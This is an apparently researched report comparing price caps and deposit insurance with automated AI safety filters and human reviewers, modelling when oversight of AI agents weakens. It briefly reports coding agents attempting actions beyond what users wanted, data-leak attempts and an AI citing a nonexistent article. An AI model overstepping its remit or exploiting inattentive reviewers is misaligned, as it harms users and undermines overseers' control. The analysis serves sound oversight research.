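# Do guarantees make people look less closely? Price caps, human reviewers and automated AI safety filters

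## What is being asked, and how do filters and reviewers work together?

A price cap is a legal maximum price for a product. Israel caps the prices of some basic foods, including milk. From 1 May 2026, a carton of 3% milk costs 7.35 shekels (about $2.45), according to Israel National News. A shopper who knows that the state caps this price may put the carton in the trolley without looking at the label. Similarly, a programmer who sees that AI-written code has passed automated checks may approve it without reading it.

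Both people rely on a guarantee, a rule or device they believe keeps something within bounds. The question is whether that belief makes people look less closely and, if so, how much harm follows. Economists have some evidence on the shopper. Sayag, Snir and Levy (2025) found in *Sticky information and price controls* that Israeli shoppers recall capped prices less accurately than uncapped ones. Evidence on people who check the work of AI systems is newer and more scattered.

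### The terms

Sellers may charge less than a price cap, but Sayag and colleagues report that retailers in Israel tend to charge the cap itself, so the price of a capped food varies little from shop to shop. The time, effort or money a buyer spends to learn another price is called the search cost. A buyer who expects to find the same price everywhere has little reason to look.

An automated safety filter is software that checks an AI system's outputs or actions and blocks or flags those it classifies as unacceptable. The output might be advice, code or a command that an AI agent is about to run on someone's computer. A reviewer is a person who examines such outputs and can stop or correct them. This takes time, much as comparing prices does for a shopper.

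A filter covers only the faults that its makers built it to detect. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, runs three security checks by default on code from its own AI agent, according to its documentation. One scans for known kinds of security weakness, another compares newly added software components against a database of malware and serious vulnerabilities, and the third searches for passwords and access keys left in the code. An invoice program that adds the tax twice could pass all three. In June 2026 the company extended the checks to agents from other firms, and GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) presents the change as a way to ensure that "every line of agent-generated code" gets the same security checks. A hurried reader could think this means the code is checked for every kind of fault.

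The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that a filter or reviewer stops. It depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. The filter caught 83% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, and about 94% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A higher catch rate can also bring more false alarms. The filter works in two stages, and the first stage alone caught about 93% of the 52 real cases but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but lowered the catch rate on the real cases to 83%.

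People's catch rates can be low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while an agent repeatedly asked permission to run commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

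### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer can check what the filter lets through, as happens on GitHub. After the automated checks, the agent tries to fix any problems they found and then submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A person must review the pull request and merge it. Neither the agent nor the user who asked for the work can approve it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by the company's AI reviewer since September 2026 also includes a verdict on whether the change looks ready to approve. This verdict does not count toward the approvals a project requires. Administrators can let the AI reviewer give an approval that does count, but this setting is off by default. Ordinarily, then, a person still has to decide, but does so just after seeing the AI reviewer's opinion that the change looks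 ready.

In the other arrangement, the reviewer sees only the outputs that the filter flags. Microsoft documents a clear example in its abuse monitoring for the AI models it hosts for business customers. Software looks for signs that a customer is misusing a model. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. Other AI models do this review by default, and Microsoft employees join where necessary. The employees can see the material only if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a suspicious pattern of use.

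Claude Code's auto mode goes further by replacing most permission requests with the filter's decision. It has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. Actions that the filter accepts run automatically. When the filter blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user, so even a blocked action may never reach a person. Ordinary permission requests return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

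Many organisations will end up with both arrangements at once. According to Anthropic, a team at Adobe lets its agents work in auto mode, where nobody watches most of the individual commands, but engineers are expected to review the finished pull requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), suggests dividing the work by risk. Automated rules would handle minor, reversible actions, while people would still review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high in impact.

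### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100, or 1%, are bad. A filter with a catch rate of 80% stops 80 of these and lets 20 through. Ignoring false alarms, 9,920 outputs pass. The residual risk is the share of those that are bad, here 20 in 9,920, or about 0.2%. It depends on both the filter and how many outputs are bad to begin with. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had been bad, the same filter would have let 200 through, and the residual risk would have been about 2.2%.

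Working without a filter, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad outputs would stop 90 of 100 and miss 10. If the reviewer's catch rate stays at 90% behind the filter, the reviewer stops 18 of the 20 bad outputs the filter missed, so two get out instead of 10.

But the calculation assumes that the reviewer's 90% stays fixed, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The reviewer used to see one bad output in every 100 and now sees one in about 500, and knows that software has already checked every output. The table shows what happens to the same 100 bad outputs as the reviewer becomes less careful.

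| | Reviewer's catch rate | Stopped by filter | Stopped by reviewer | Bad outputs that get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Filter, same care | 90% | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Filter, less care | 70% | 80 | 14 | 6 |
| Filter, much less care | 50% | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter, little care | 30% | 80 | 6 | 14 |

At a catch rate of 70%, the filter lowers the final count of bad outputs by four, instead of the eight it would if reviewers stayed as careful as before. That lost half is the offset, the part of a guarantee's benefit that disappears because people take less care. At a catch rate of 50%, the offset cancels the whole benefit, and below that the organisation would have done better without the filter.

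The general condition is short. Write *f* for the filter's catch rate, *r* for the reviewer's catch rate with no filter and *s* for the reviewer's catch rate behind one. Without the filter, a share 1 − *r* of the bad outputs gets out. With it, the share is (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). The filter makes the result worse when

(1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*.

In the extreme case, the reviewer stops reading altogether, so *s* is zero and the inequality reduces to *r* > *f*. A filter can therefore leave an organisation worse off only if the reviewer, working alone, was better than the filter. Anthropic's paid testers were much worse. They let through about 86% of the dangerous commands and the filter let through 11%, so on that test the filter alone would do better than the testers alone. A specialist who reads every change to a bank's payment system might do better than the filter.

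The table also assumes that the 20 bad outputs left after filtering are no harder to spot than the original 100. If the filter removes the obvious faults, the remaining ones will be subtler, and the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them even when reading as carefully as before. A lower catch rate behind a filter is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the researcher has compared the same faults with and without the filter.

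A reviewer who sees only flagged outputs has far less to read. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported, the filter would flag about 40 of the 9,900 good outputs along with the 80 bad ones, so the reviewer would read about 120 items instead of nearly 10,000. The 20 bad outputs that the filter missed get out whatever the reviewer does, and a careless reviewer can add to them by approving some of the 80. In this setup, the system's designers, rather than the reviewer, withdrew human attention from the unflagged outputs.

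### Three claims that people run together

People who worry that safety filters make reviewers careless often make three claims at once: that reviewers pay less attention when a filter is present, that they are wrong to do so, and that the final result is worse than with no filter. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that a guarantee reduces attention, a study has to compare similar people looking at similar things with and without one. Anthropic's experiment did not do this. It shows that people who click through permission requests catch few dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But the testers had no filter to rely on, so the decline points to repetition or fatigue. The experiment does not show whether adding a filter would make matters worse or help by sparing people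 most of the requests.

Whether a fall in attention is a mistake depends on what closer reading would have found and how long it would have taken. Suppose each output takes three minutes to read. A perfect reviewer then spends about five hours for every bad output found with no filter, and about 25 hours behind the filter. Spending 25 hours is absurd if the typical fault is a clumsy sentence, but worthwhile if it is a command that deletes a company's customer records. A model of the reviewer's attention can make this trade-off exact. Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its real reliability and the stakes justify, so a reviewer who reads less than before is not necessarily complacent.

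Programmers already make judgements of this kind. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they supervise AI agents. Three said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment such as a sandbox, which limits what it can affect. This is sensible if the sandbox does contain the damage, but not if it has a gap they do not know about. Their behaviour would look the same in both cases, so an observer needs to know how good the sandbox is before calling anyone careless.

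To show that the final result is worse, a study must measure the whole system, filter and people together, against a stated alternative. The choice of alternative can reverse the conclusion. Anthropic says its own filter, with a 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for those who examined every action carefully. The same caution applies to price caps. Sayag and colleagues regard their shoppers' inattention as consistent with rational choice, though probably costly, and conclude that some of the intended benefits of price control may be lost. This falls well short of showing that shoppers would be better off without the cap. In some economic models, a cap does leave buyers paying more, even though they are not careless and search exactly as much as is worthwhile for them.

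## Do consumers pay less attention to what the state guarantees?

Israel introduced price controls in July 1985 as part of a programme to reduce inflation, and the state still caps the prices of 21 food products. This let Sayag and colleagues ask people about capped and uncapped foods on the same shopping trip. They treated a shopper's error in remembering a price as a sign of how little attention the shopper had paid to it.

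### The supermarket survey

The researchers surveyed 855 people leaving 13 supermarkets, 500 of them in early 2016 and 355 in the first half of 2019. Each person went through a list of 20 foods, picked out those they had just bought and gave the prices from memory. The average shopper had bought about four. At the end, shoppers said which foods on the list they thought had regulated prices.

The list had ten pairs, each with a capped food and a similar uncapped one. White cheese, a soft spread, went with cottage cheese, which comes in the same 250-gram size and is eaten in much the same way. Butter went with margarine, cow's milk with soy milk, and ordinary eggs with cage-free or omega-enriched ones. Some matches were looser, such as salt with sugar in 2016 and with black pepper in 2019.

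To measure the error, the researchers divided the recalled price by the actual price, took the natural logarithm and ignored the sign. For small errors, the result is close to the ordinary percentage error. If a food costs 6 shekels, a shopper who remembers 5 makes an error of 18%, and one who remembers 7 makes an error of 15%.

Shoppers were off by an average of 27.3% overall, 30.8% for capped foods and 22.3% for uncapped ones. This gap is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce one at least as large nearly one time in ten. Simple averages also mix different foods and shops, so the researchers ran regressions comparing capped and uncapped foods with other things held constant. The table shows how much larger the errors were for capped foods, in percentage points except in the last column.

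| What the comparison holds constant | Both rounds | 2016 | 2019 | Both rounds, in shekels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket and food pair | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Also the food's price and the shopper's background and habits | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.6 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Also differences between supermarkets within each food pair | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.13 (not significant) |
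| The same shopper buying both foods in a pair | 6.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.34 |

The bottom row is the most persuasive because it rests on people who bought, say, both white cheese and cottage cheese, so differences between kinds of shopper cannot explain the gap. But the gap is small in money. For milk, which cost 5.72 shekels on average in those years, 3.4 to 6.3 percentage points comes to between 0.19 and 0.36 shekels. Shoppers were bad at remembering both kinds of price and somewhat worse at remembering the capped ones.

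If shoppers paid equal attention to every price, they should have known the capped ones better, not worse, because capped prices change less often and differ less between shops. Monthly records from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics show that the price of capped milk lasted about 55 months on average, compared with 10 for soy milk. White cheese kept its price for 53 months, compared with 21 for cottage cheese. The standard deviation of ordinary egg prices across shops, a measure of their spread, was under 1% of the average price, compared with 22% for cage-free and omega eggs. (Uncapped foods often come in more package sizes, which exaggerates the contrast.) Shoppers also had plenty of practice with capped foods, which made up at least 60% of the units sold in six of the ten pairs.

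### Why a stable price may get less attention

Sayag and colleagues explain the result with sticky information, the theory that people update their knowledge only occasionally, and less often for things that seldom change. In *Inattentive Consumers*, Reis (2004) derived this behaviour from the cost of keeping up to date.

In the model, a person's income changes unpredictably, and it takes time or money to find out about the changes and work out a new spending plan. So the person makes a plan, follows it while ignoring the news, and decides in advance when to look again. Waiting longer saves on planning but lets the plan drift further from what the person would choose with current information. Under Reis's assumptions about income and attitudes to risk, the best gap between updates is

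*d*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(1 + √(4*K* / (*ασ*²))).

Here *K* is the cost of each update, *σ*² is the variance of the shocks to the person's wealth, *α* measures how much the person dislikes risk, and *r* is the interest rate. The gap is longer when updates cost more, and shorter when shocks are larger, the person dislikes risk more or the interest rate is higher.

Even a small cost can justify a long gap between updates, because a slightly outdated plan is nearly as good as the best one. With one set of American income estimates, a cost of $30 per update makes the best gap just over two years, but with another set it is only two and a half quarters. Greater stability lengthens the gap. If the typical shock in the two-year case is half as large, the best gap grows to nearly four years.

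The same reasoning applies to food prices. The price of milk rarely changes, so a sensible shopper seldom checks it. Sayag and colleagues therefore predict that shoppers will make larger errors when recalling the prices of capped foods.

But that last step needs an assumption that Reis's formula lacks. Halving the shocks makes the gap between checks about 1.9 times as long, but something that moves half as much each quarter still drifts about 30% less over the longer gap. By the formula alone, people should check the milk price less often and still be closer to the truth. Errors would be larger if shoppers also forgot prices. Someone who last noticed the price of milk three years ago may have only a vague idea of it, even if it hasn't changed since, while someone who compares yoghurt prices every week remembers a recent figure.

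Forgetting is plausible, but the survey did not measure it. The result is therefore better evidence for the general idea that people pay attention where they expect to learn something than for Reis's particular model. Sayag and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may also fit some models of rational inattention, the theory that people choose how much to find out by weighing the value of the information against the effort it takes.

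### How firm is the finding?

The gap was smaller in 2019. The four estimates for that round range from 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 to 6.3 in 2016. One of the four is not significant, and the estimate of 1.0 is doubtful too. The paper gives its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, as 0.000, which looks like a misprint because the other three standard errors are 0.012 to 0.014. With a standard error of that size, the estimate would not be significant.

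Wild guesses also affect the size of the gap. The main results leave out 103 answers with errors above 100%. Including them raises the combined estimates for the two rounds to between 5.9 and 10.1 points. Leaving out all answers with errors above 50% lowers the estimates to between 1.6 and 3.0 points. Errors are larger for capped foods either way, but much of the gap comes from a minority of answers that were far off.

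Capped foods are also mostly cheaper, which makes percentage errors misleading. A shopper who misremembers every price by one shekel will make a larger percentage error on a cheap food than on an expensive one, even after paying equal attention to both. Measuring the errors in shekels avoids this problem, but then two of the four estimates are not significant, and one of those two has the opposite sign. Sayag and colleagues still conclude that shoppers tend to make larger errors on capped prices, but the shekel results alone are too mixed to show this.

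Their better answer comes from two pairs of foods in which the price difference is small or reversed. White cheese costs about a fifth less than cottage cheese, and butter costs more than margarine. Across the two pairs combined, errors on the capped food were still 3.6 to 5.0 points larger.

However, Israelis may know the price of cottage cheese especially well, because it rose by 43% between 2006 and 2011, which led to a consumer boycott and then to mass protests over the cost of living. When the researchers drop the cheese pair from the full sample, the gap does not shrink, but in most of the remaining pairs the capped food is much cheaper than the other food. The test of similarly priced foods avoids that problem, but about two thirds of its observations come from the cheese pair. Avoiding both problems would require comparing butter and margarine alone, and the paper does not report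 that comparison.

Recall is also an imperfect measure of whether shoppers look at prices. A shopper may read the label on the milk and immediately forget the price because there is no other price to compare it with, or may know the price without looking because it has been the same for four years. The survey results therefore don't show whether people failed to look or failed to remember. Filming shoppers at the shelf or tracking their eyes would measure attention more directly.

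### Stable prices or trust in the cap?

If shoppers do pay less attention to capped prices, there are at least two possible reasons. The first is that these prices hardly change, so shoppers learn little by looking. The second is that shoppers trust the state to keep the prices low, and would look less even if they did change. Sayag and colleagues discuss the second explanation, which a reviewer of their paper raised, and say they cannot rule it out. They point out that the gap persists even where the capped food costs more than its partner. But a shopper could still believe that the state keeps butter cheaper than it would otherwise be, even if margarine costs less.

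If rarely finding anything new is enough to reduce attention, people who check AI outputs will read less carefully when they seldom see a fault, even if they don't know the outputs are filtered. If trust is the cause, merely announcing a filter could make them less careful from their first day, even if the filter is poor.

The shoppers correctly said whether a food's price was regulated 67.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If those who did not know guessed, they knew the answer for only about 35% of the foods. Trust in a cap can hardly affect shoppers who do not know it exists, but they may still notice that the price of the milk they buy every week never seems to move. Price stability is therefore the likelier explanation for many purchases, though trust could still play a part among shoppers who knew about the caps.

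The survey asked shoppers which of the 20 foods had regulated prices, but the published regressions use only each shopper's overall score on those questions. The individual answers could be used to test whether shoppers make larger errors on uncapped foods that they wrongly believe the state controls. Larger errors on those foods would point to trust, since no cap keeps their prices stable.

Capped sliced white bread stayed at the same price for about 20 months at a time, and uncapped pita for about 18. A large gap in attention between the two would therefore be hard to explain by how often their prices change. It could still come from differences between shops, because pita prices vary much more from one shop to another.

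More seriously, the survey has no data on the same food both with and without a price cap. The state chose which foods to control decades ago, and their prices have been steadier ever since. To isolate the effect of trust, a study needs a guarantee that begins on a known date, covers only some people, and does not itself make what it guarantees more stable.

### When Russia insured bank deposits

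Deposit insurance comes closer to this. It is a promise to repay people, usually up to a limit, if their bank fails. Without it, depositors have good reason to watch their bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They can withdraw their savings from a bank with little capital, or demand a higher interest rate to stay. Economists call this market discipline.

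Russians learned the value of watching their banks when banking crises in the 1990s, above all in 1998, bankrupted many of the largest banks serving households and left tens of thousands of depositors unpaid (Karas, Pyle and Schoors, *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk*, 2021). Over the next five years, banks with less capital had more trouble attracting deposits from both households and firms.

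In December 2003 Russia passed a law that insured households' deposits but not those of firms. The scheme, which banks began to join in September 2004, repaid deposits of up to 100,000 roubles in full. By January 2005 it covered 381 banks and more than 32 million accounts, with an average balance of 13,600 roubles, or about $500. About 98% of these accounts were below the limit. Almost all households with accounts in the scheme therefore had nothing to lose if their bank failed, but firms could still lose their deposits.

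Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2013), in *Deposit Insurance, Banking Crises, and Market Discipline*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They measured how strongly deposits responded to a bank's capital before and after the reform, and compared the change among households with the change among firms. As an invented example, suppose an extra percentage point of capital brought a bank 2% more deposits from each group before the reform, but 0.5% more from households and 1.8% from firms afterwards. The response would have weakened by 1.5 points among households and 0.2 among firms, so the estimated effect of insurance would be the difference, 1.3 points. Subtracting the firms' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a growing economy.

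Households became markedly less sensitive to bank capital after the reform. *The effect of deposit insurance on market discipline* (Karas, Pyle and Schoors, 2010), an earlier version of the study, found no such decline among firms.

There was a small banking crisis in the spring and summer of 2004, and in July parliament temporarily insured household deposits at banks outside the scheme. A crisis normally makes depositors more alert. The researchers found that insurance weakened this reaction, and they call this its "numbing effect". They also checked whether households and firms had responded differently to the crisis, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

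Private banks' capital fell from an average of 29% of their assets in the third quarter of 2004 to 19% in early 2008, so greater stability is a poor explanation for why households responded less to it. The change for households was that someone else would now cover their losses. The study is therefore much better evidence than the supermarket survey that a guarantee itself can weaken people's response to risk, though it assumes that, without insurance, the behaviour of households and firms would have changed in parallel.

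The Russian researchers also didn't observe whether households read about their banks. A household might keep reading but see no reason to move its money. *Do Depositors Monitor Banks Using Accounting Information*, a study of American banks, addresses this problem by counting how often depositors download banks' financial reports. More downloads were associated with a fall in uninsured deposits when a bank's profitability was getting worse, but not when it was improving. Reading and withdrawing seem to go together among people with money at risk. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the Russian households also read less, though neither study shows this directly.

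### How much of the loss is covered

Full insurance is an extreme guarantee. A fully insured depositor who ignores the bank's accounts is hardly careless, since reading them would save no money. *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, another study that resembles a natural experiment, examines partial cover. Market discipline fell significantly once insurance covered more than 60% of deposits, and it disappeared at 100%. Partly insured depositors still had a reason to respond to risk because they could lose some of their money.

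According to *Deposit Insurance and Depositor Monitoring* (Anderson, Richardson and Yang, 2017), when Congress created federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, it limited cover to $5,000 so that small savers would not panic and withdraw their money, while firms and investors with larger sums would still have a reason to watch the banks.

Martinez Peria and Schmukler, by contrast, found in 2001 that deposit insurance did not appear to weaken market discipline in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, perhaps because depositors doubted that the insurer would pay or wanted to avoid waiting for their money. Karas and colleagues point out that this study compared fully insured deposits with larger, partly insured ones, and that people with large deposits may be better informed or more worried about losses to begin with. The Russian study follows the same two groups through a change in the law, so it gives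 stronger evidence about the effect of introducing insurance, at least in a country where depositors had recently lost money.

Banks may also take more risk when depositors stop watching. In a 2021 paper, Karas and colleagues found that Russian private banks that relied more on household deposits before the reform, and so lost more market discipline, later showed larger increases in risk, including more bad loans and a higher rate of failure. The pattern held when the researchers compared them with state-owned and foreign banks, whose depositors had seen little change in their insurance. Deposit insurance can also prevent the panics that bring down sound banks, so these findings don't make it a mistake. But when a bank failed, most of the cost fell on the insurance fund rather than on the households that had stopped watching, and all participating banks pay into that fund, including the careful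 ones.

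## When does it pay a reviewer to stop looking?

A fully insured depositor loses nothing by ignoring the bank's accounts. A reviewer behind a filter is rarely so well protected, because some bad outputs still get through and someone bears the consequences. But reading takes effort, so at some point the remaining faults are too rare to be worth looking for. The theory of rational inattention gives a way to work out where that point is.

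### Putting a price on attention

The theory began with *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which proposed a model in which people can take in information only at a limited rate. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) removed this fixed limit. In its model, a person choosing between several options can first study them in any way and in any detail, but each unit of uncertainty they remove is counted against the benefit they get from their choice.

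The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*P*₁ log *P*₁ + *P*₂ log *P*₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the truth. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of three bits, because three well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right one.

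Entropy is lower when one possibility is much more likely than the others. An output with a 1% chance of being bad has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. With ideal questions, sorting 100 such outputs into good and bad would take eight or nine questions on average. This is fewer than one per output because a single question, such as "Is anything wrong with the first 50?", can cover a whole batch.

The information in an inspection is the average amount by which it reduces entropy. Matějka and McKay justify basing the cost on this measure on the grounds that the cost is then proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so the unit is about 1.44 bits.

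### The reviewer's threshold

Suppose a share *b* of the outputs is bad. The reviewer loses *L* by passing a bad output and *B* by blocking a good one, and pays *k* for each nat of information (about 1.44 bits). *L* is the reviewer's own loss, which may be smaller than the harm to everyone else. For example, if *L* is $100, *B* is $10 and *k* is $20, then *L*/*k* is 5, *B*/*k* is 0.5 and one bit of information costs about $14.

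If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, passing everything unread costs $10,000, while finding every bad output would cost about $11,200 in attention. The best plan is to read somewhat carefully and accept some mistakes.

However the reviewer reads, the outputs end up in two piles, passed and blocked. Write *p* for the share of bad outputs in the passed pile and *q* for the share in the blocked pile. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, derived a simple condition for the best plan. Take the share of bad outputs in each pile and divide it by e^(payoff/*k*), where the payoff is what the reviewer gets by treating a bad output that way. The answer must be the same for both piles. The same must hold for good outputs. Passing a bad output has a payoff of −*L*, blocking a good one has a payoff of −*B*, and correct decisions have a payoff of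 zero, so

*q* = *p* e^(*L*/*k*)

1 − *q* = (1 − *p*) e^(−*B*/*k*).

Adding the two equations removes *q* and leaves 1 = *p* e^(*L*/*k*) + (1 − *p*) e^(−*B*/*k*). Solving for *p* gives the threshold, *b*\*:

*b*\* = (1 − e^(−*B*/*k*)) / (e^(*L*/*k*) − e^(−*B*/*k*)).

In the example, *b*\* is 0.266%, so the first equation gives *q* = 39.5%. The reviewer therefore blocks an output when there is about a 40% chance that it is bad. That is reasonable when a missed fault counts ten times as much as a needless block.

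The formula does not include *b*, the original share of bad outputs. A reviewer who reads at all will read just carefully enough to bring the passed pile down to 0.266% bad, whether the outputs started at 1% or 5%. If the outputs start below 0.266%, the reviewer cannot do this, because the two piles together must contain the original share of bad outputs, and piles that are 0.266% and 39.5% bad cannot average less than 0.266%. The best plan is then to pass everything unread. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that a rationally inattentive person may never choose some of the available options, and in this case the reviewer never chooses to block.

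The threshold depends heavily on the price of attention and on the stakes. If *k* doubles to $40, *b*\* rises to 1.9%, and the reviewer reads nothing even without a filter. If *L* doubles to $200 and *k* stays at $20, *b*\* falls to about 0.002%, roughly 150 times lower than at the original *L*. This sensitivity to the stakes is a reason to test the model before trusting its numbers.

A related model may help explain why whole societies neglect unlikely dangers. In *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), people with limited attention plan for different situations and tend to be unprepared for the improbable ones. The paper's motivating cases are the Fukushima nuclear accident and the global financial crisis.

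### What a filter changes

These papers do not discuss AI safety filters. This report applies the model to one, and the results are predictions that still need testing. The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the filter's catch rate, the filter blocks no good outputs, and the faults it misses are no harder to spot than those it catches. The table covers 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad.

| Filter's catch rate | Bad outputs reaching the reviewer | Reviewer's catch rate | Cost of attention | Good outputs blocked | Bad outputs that get out |
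|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 74% | $5,070 | 113 | 26 |
| 50% | 50 | 47% | $1,840 | 36 | 26 |
| 70% | 30 | 12% | $300 | 5 | 26 |
| 80% | 20 | 0% | $0 | 0 | 20 |
| 95% | 5 | 0% | $0 | 0 | 5 |

A filter that catches half or even 70% of the bad outputs makes almost no difference to how many get out, because the reviewer does less and 0.266% of the outputs that pass are still bad. Similarly, a heater with a thermostat runs less when the sun warms the room, so the temperature stays the same. Once the filter catches about 74% of bad outputs, the share of bad outputs left for the reviewer is below the threshold, and the reviewer stops reading. From then on, every improvement in the filter lowers the number that get out.

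Caplin and Dean call the underlying result "locally invariant posteriors". A posterior is what someone believes after looking. Here, it is the chance that an output is bad, given the reviewer's decision to pass or block it. "Locally invariant" means that this chance stays the same when the original share of bad outputs changes modestly.

The reviewer looks less closely behind a filter because each bad output becomes more expensive to catch. The attention needed for each catch costs about $69 with no filter, $78 behind the 50% filter and $83 behind the 70% filter. The reviewer also blocks about one and a half good outputs for each bad one caught, which costs $15 and reduces the value of a catch to $85. At the threshold where it pays to stop looking, the attention needed for a catch also costs $85.

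If the reviewer had kept catching 74% of the bad outputs that passed the 50% filter, only 13 would have got out instead of 26. The drop in the reviewer's catch rate therefore offsets all of that filter's benefit. It offsets about 71% of the benefit with the 80% filter, but only 15% with the 95% filter.

Even so, the 50% filter reduces the reviewer's total cost, which includes attention, missed faults and needless blocks, from about $8,820 to $4,830. The whole benefit comes from saved time and fewer good outputs blocked. An organisation that bought the filter to reduce the number of bad outputs reaching customers would see no improvement, even though the filter worked as advertised and nobody was careless.

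### When the reviewer overrates the filter

Now suppose the reviewer overestimates the filter, believing that it catches 95% of bad outputs when it catches only 50%. The reviewer expects just 0.05% of the remaining outputs to be bad, far below the threshold, and so passes them all unread. As a result, 50 bad outputs get out, nearly twice as many as with no filter.

A smaller mistake also does harm. If the reviewer thinks the 50% filter catches 70% of bad outputs and inspects accordingly, the reviewer will catch only 12% of the bad outputs that get past it, instead of 47%, and 44 will get out. But if the filter catches more than 74% of bad outputs, which is what this reviewer catches alone, fewer will get out than with no filter, even if the reviewer reads nothing.

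Underrating a filter has the opposite effect. If the reviewer doesn't know about an 80% filter and keeps inspecting as before, about 5 bad outputs get out, compared with 20 when the reviewer does know. But the reviewer also does a lot of reading that isn't worthwhile by their own valuation.

Users can easily overrate a filter. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code caught a larger share of artificial attempts to leak data than of real cases of overreach, so a user who remembers only the higher catch rate will expect too much. Other users may misunderstand what a check covers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites earlier research finding that experienced developers supervising coding agents tend to assume code is correct if it passes unit tests, which are small automated checks on individual parts of a program.

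The mistake can also last, because a reviewer who reads nothing finds no faults and has no reason to doubt the filter. The reviewer has to learn of it some other way, perhaps from a customer's complaint or by chance. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), for example, decided to check more after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The reviewer also has little reason to investigate. Passing everything unread behind the 50% filter costs the reviewer $5,000 over 10,000 outputs, compared with $4,830 for the best plan. Overrating the filter therefore costs the reviewer only about $170, because the time saved almost makes up for the extra faults. But 24 more bad outputs get out, and the people who receive them don't benefit from the time saved.

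### How people behave in the laboratory

These predictions depend on people adjusting their attention roughly as the theory assumes. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested this by showing students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asking them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so students could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did.

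One experiment showed that people look more closely when they have more to gain from it. Students could take a safe payment or choose a risky option that was slightly better when there were 51 red balls and worse when there were 49. When there were 51, they chose the risky option 28% of the time. In a separate round, the researchers added a third option that paid very well with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made knowing the number much more useful. The students then chose the original risky option 56% of the time when there were 51. If they had always looked equally hard, adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular.

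The next experiment varied the reward for telling 49 red balls from 51. Students earned points, and each point raised their chance of winning $40 by one percentage point. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 points to 95. The behaviour of 81% of the 52 students was consistent with weighing the benefit of information against the effort of getting it.

The results were much less consistent with a constant price per unit of information. At such a price, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should make practically no mistakes for 95. Accuracy rose less than this. Individual students showed the same pattern, so it was not just an effect of averaging people with different costs, which makes a group seem to respond more slowly than any one of them. In 221 comparisons of one student's accuracy at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less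 than a constant price implies in 66 and significantly more in only 8. Caplin and Dean had found the same weak response in an earlier experiment with 87 people and rewards of $2 to $30. The model's prediction that doubling the stakes lowers the threshold 150-fold is therefore hard to believe.

Filters change how common faults are rather than how much they matter, so another of Dean and Neligh's experiments is more relevant. Its 54 participants had to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, for a $10 prize. Each person did four rounds in random order. In one, the two numbers were equally likely. In the others, the researchers told participants that one number had a 60%, 75% or 85% chance of being right. This resembles telling a reviewer that a filter has made good outputs more common.

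The researchers used each person's choices in the equal round to work out how sure that person became before choosing. Someone who was right 70% of the time when choosing 47, for example, should choose 47 every time without looking in a round where it has a probability of 75%, because they are already surer than looking made them in the equal round. Between 27% and 35% of people in this position always gave the same answer, depending on the round, compared with only 0% to 13% of those for whom looking should still have been worthwhile. The theory therefore predicts who is more likely to stop, but most of the people who should have stopped did not.

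The experiment gave more support to the other half of the prediction, that people who still look become just as sure as in the equal round. Only one of the six comparisons showed a difference significant even at the 10% level. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed smaller differences. The unlikely number of balls also came up at least 15% of the time, whereas a reviewer behind a good filter may see one fault in 500 outputs.

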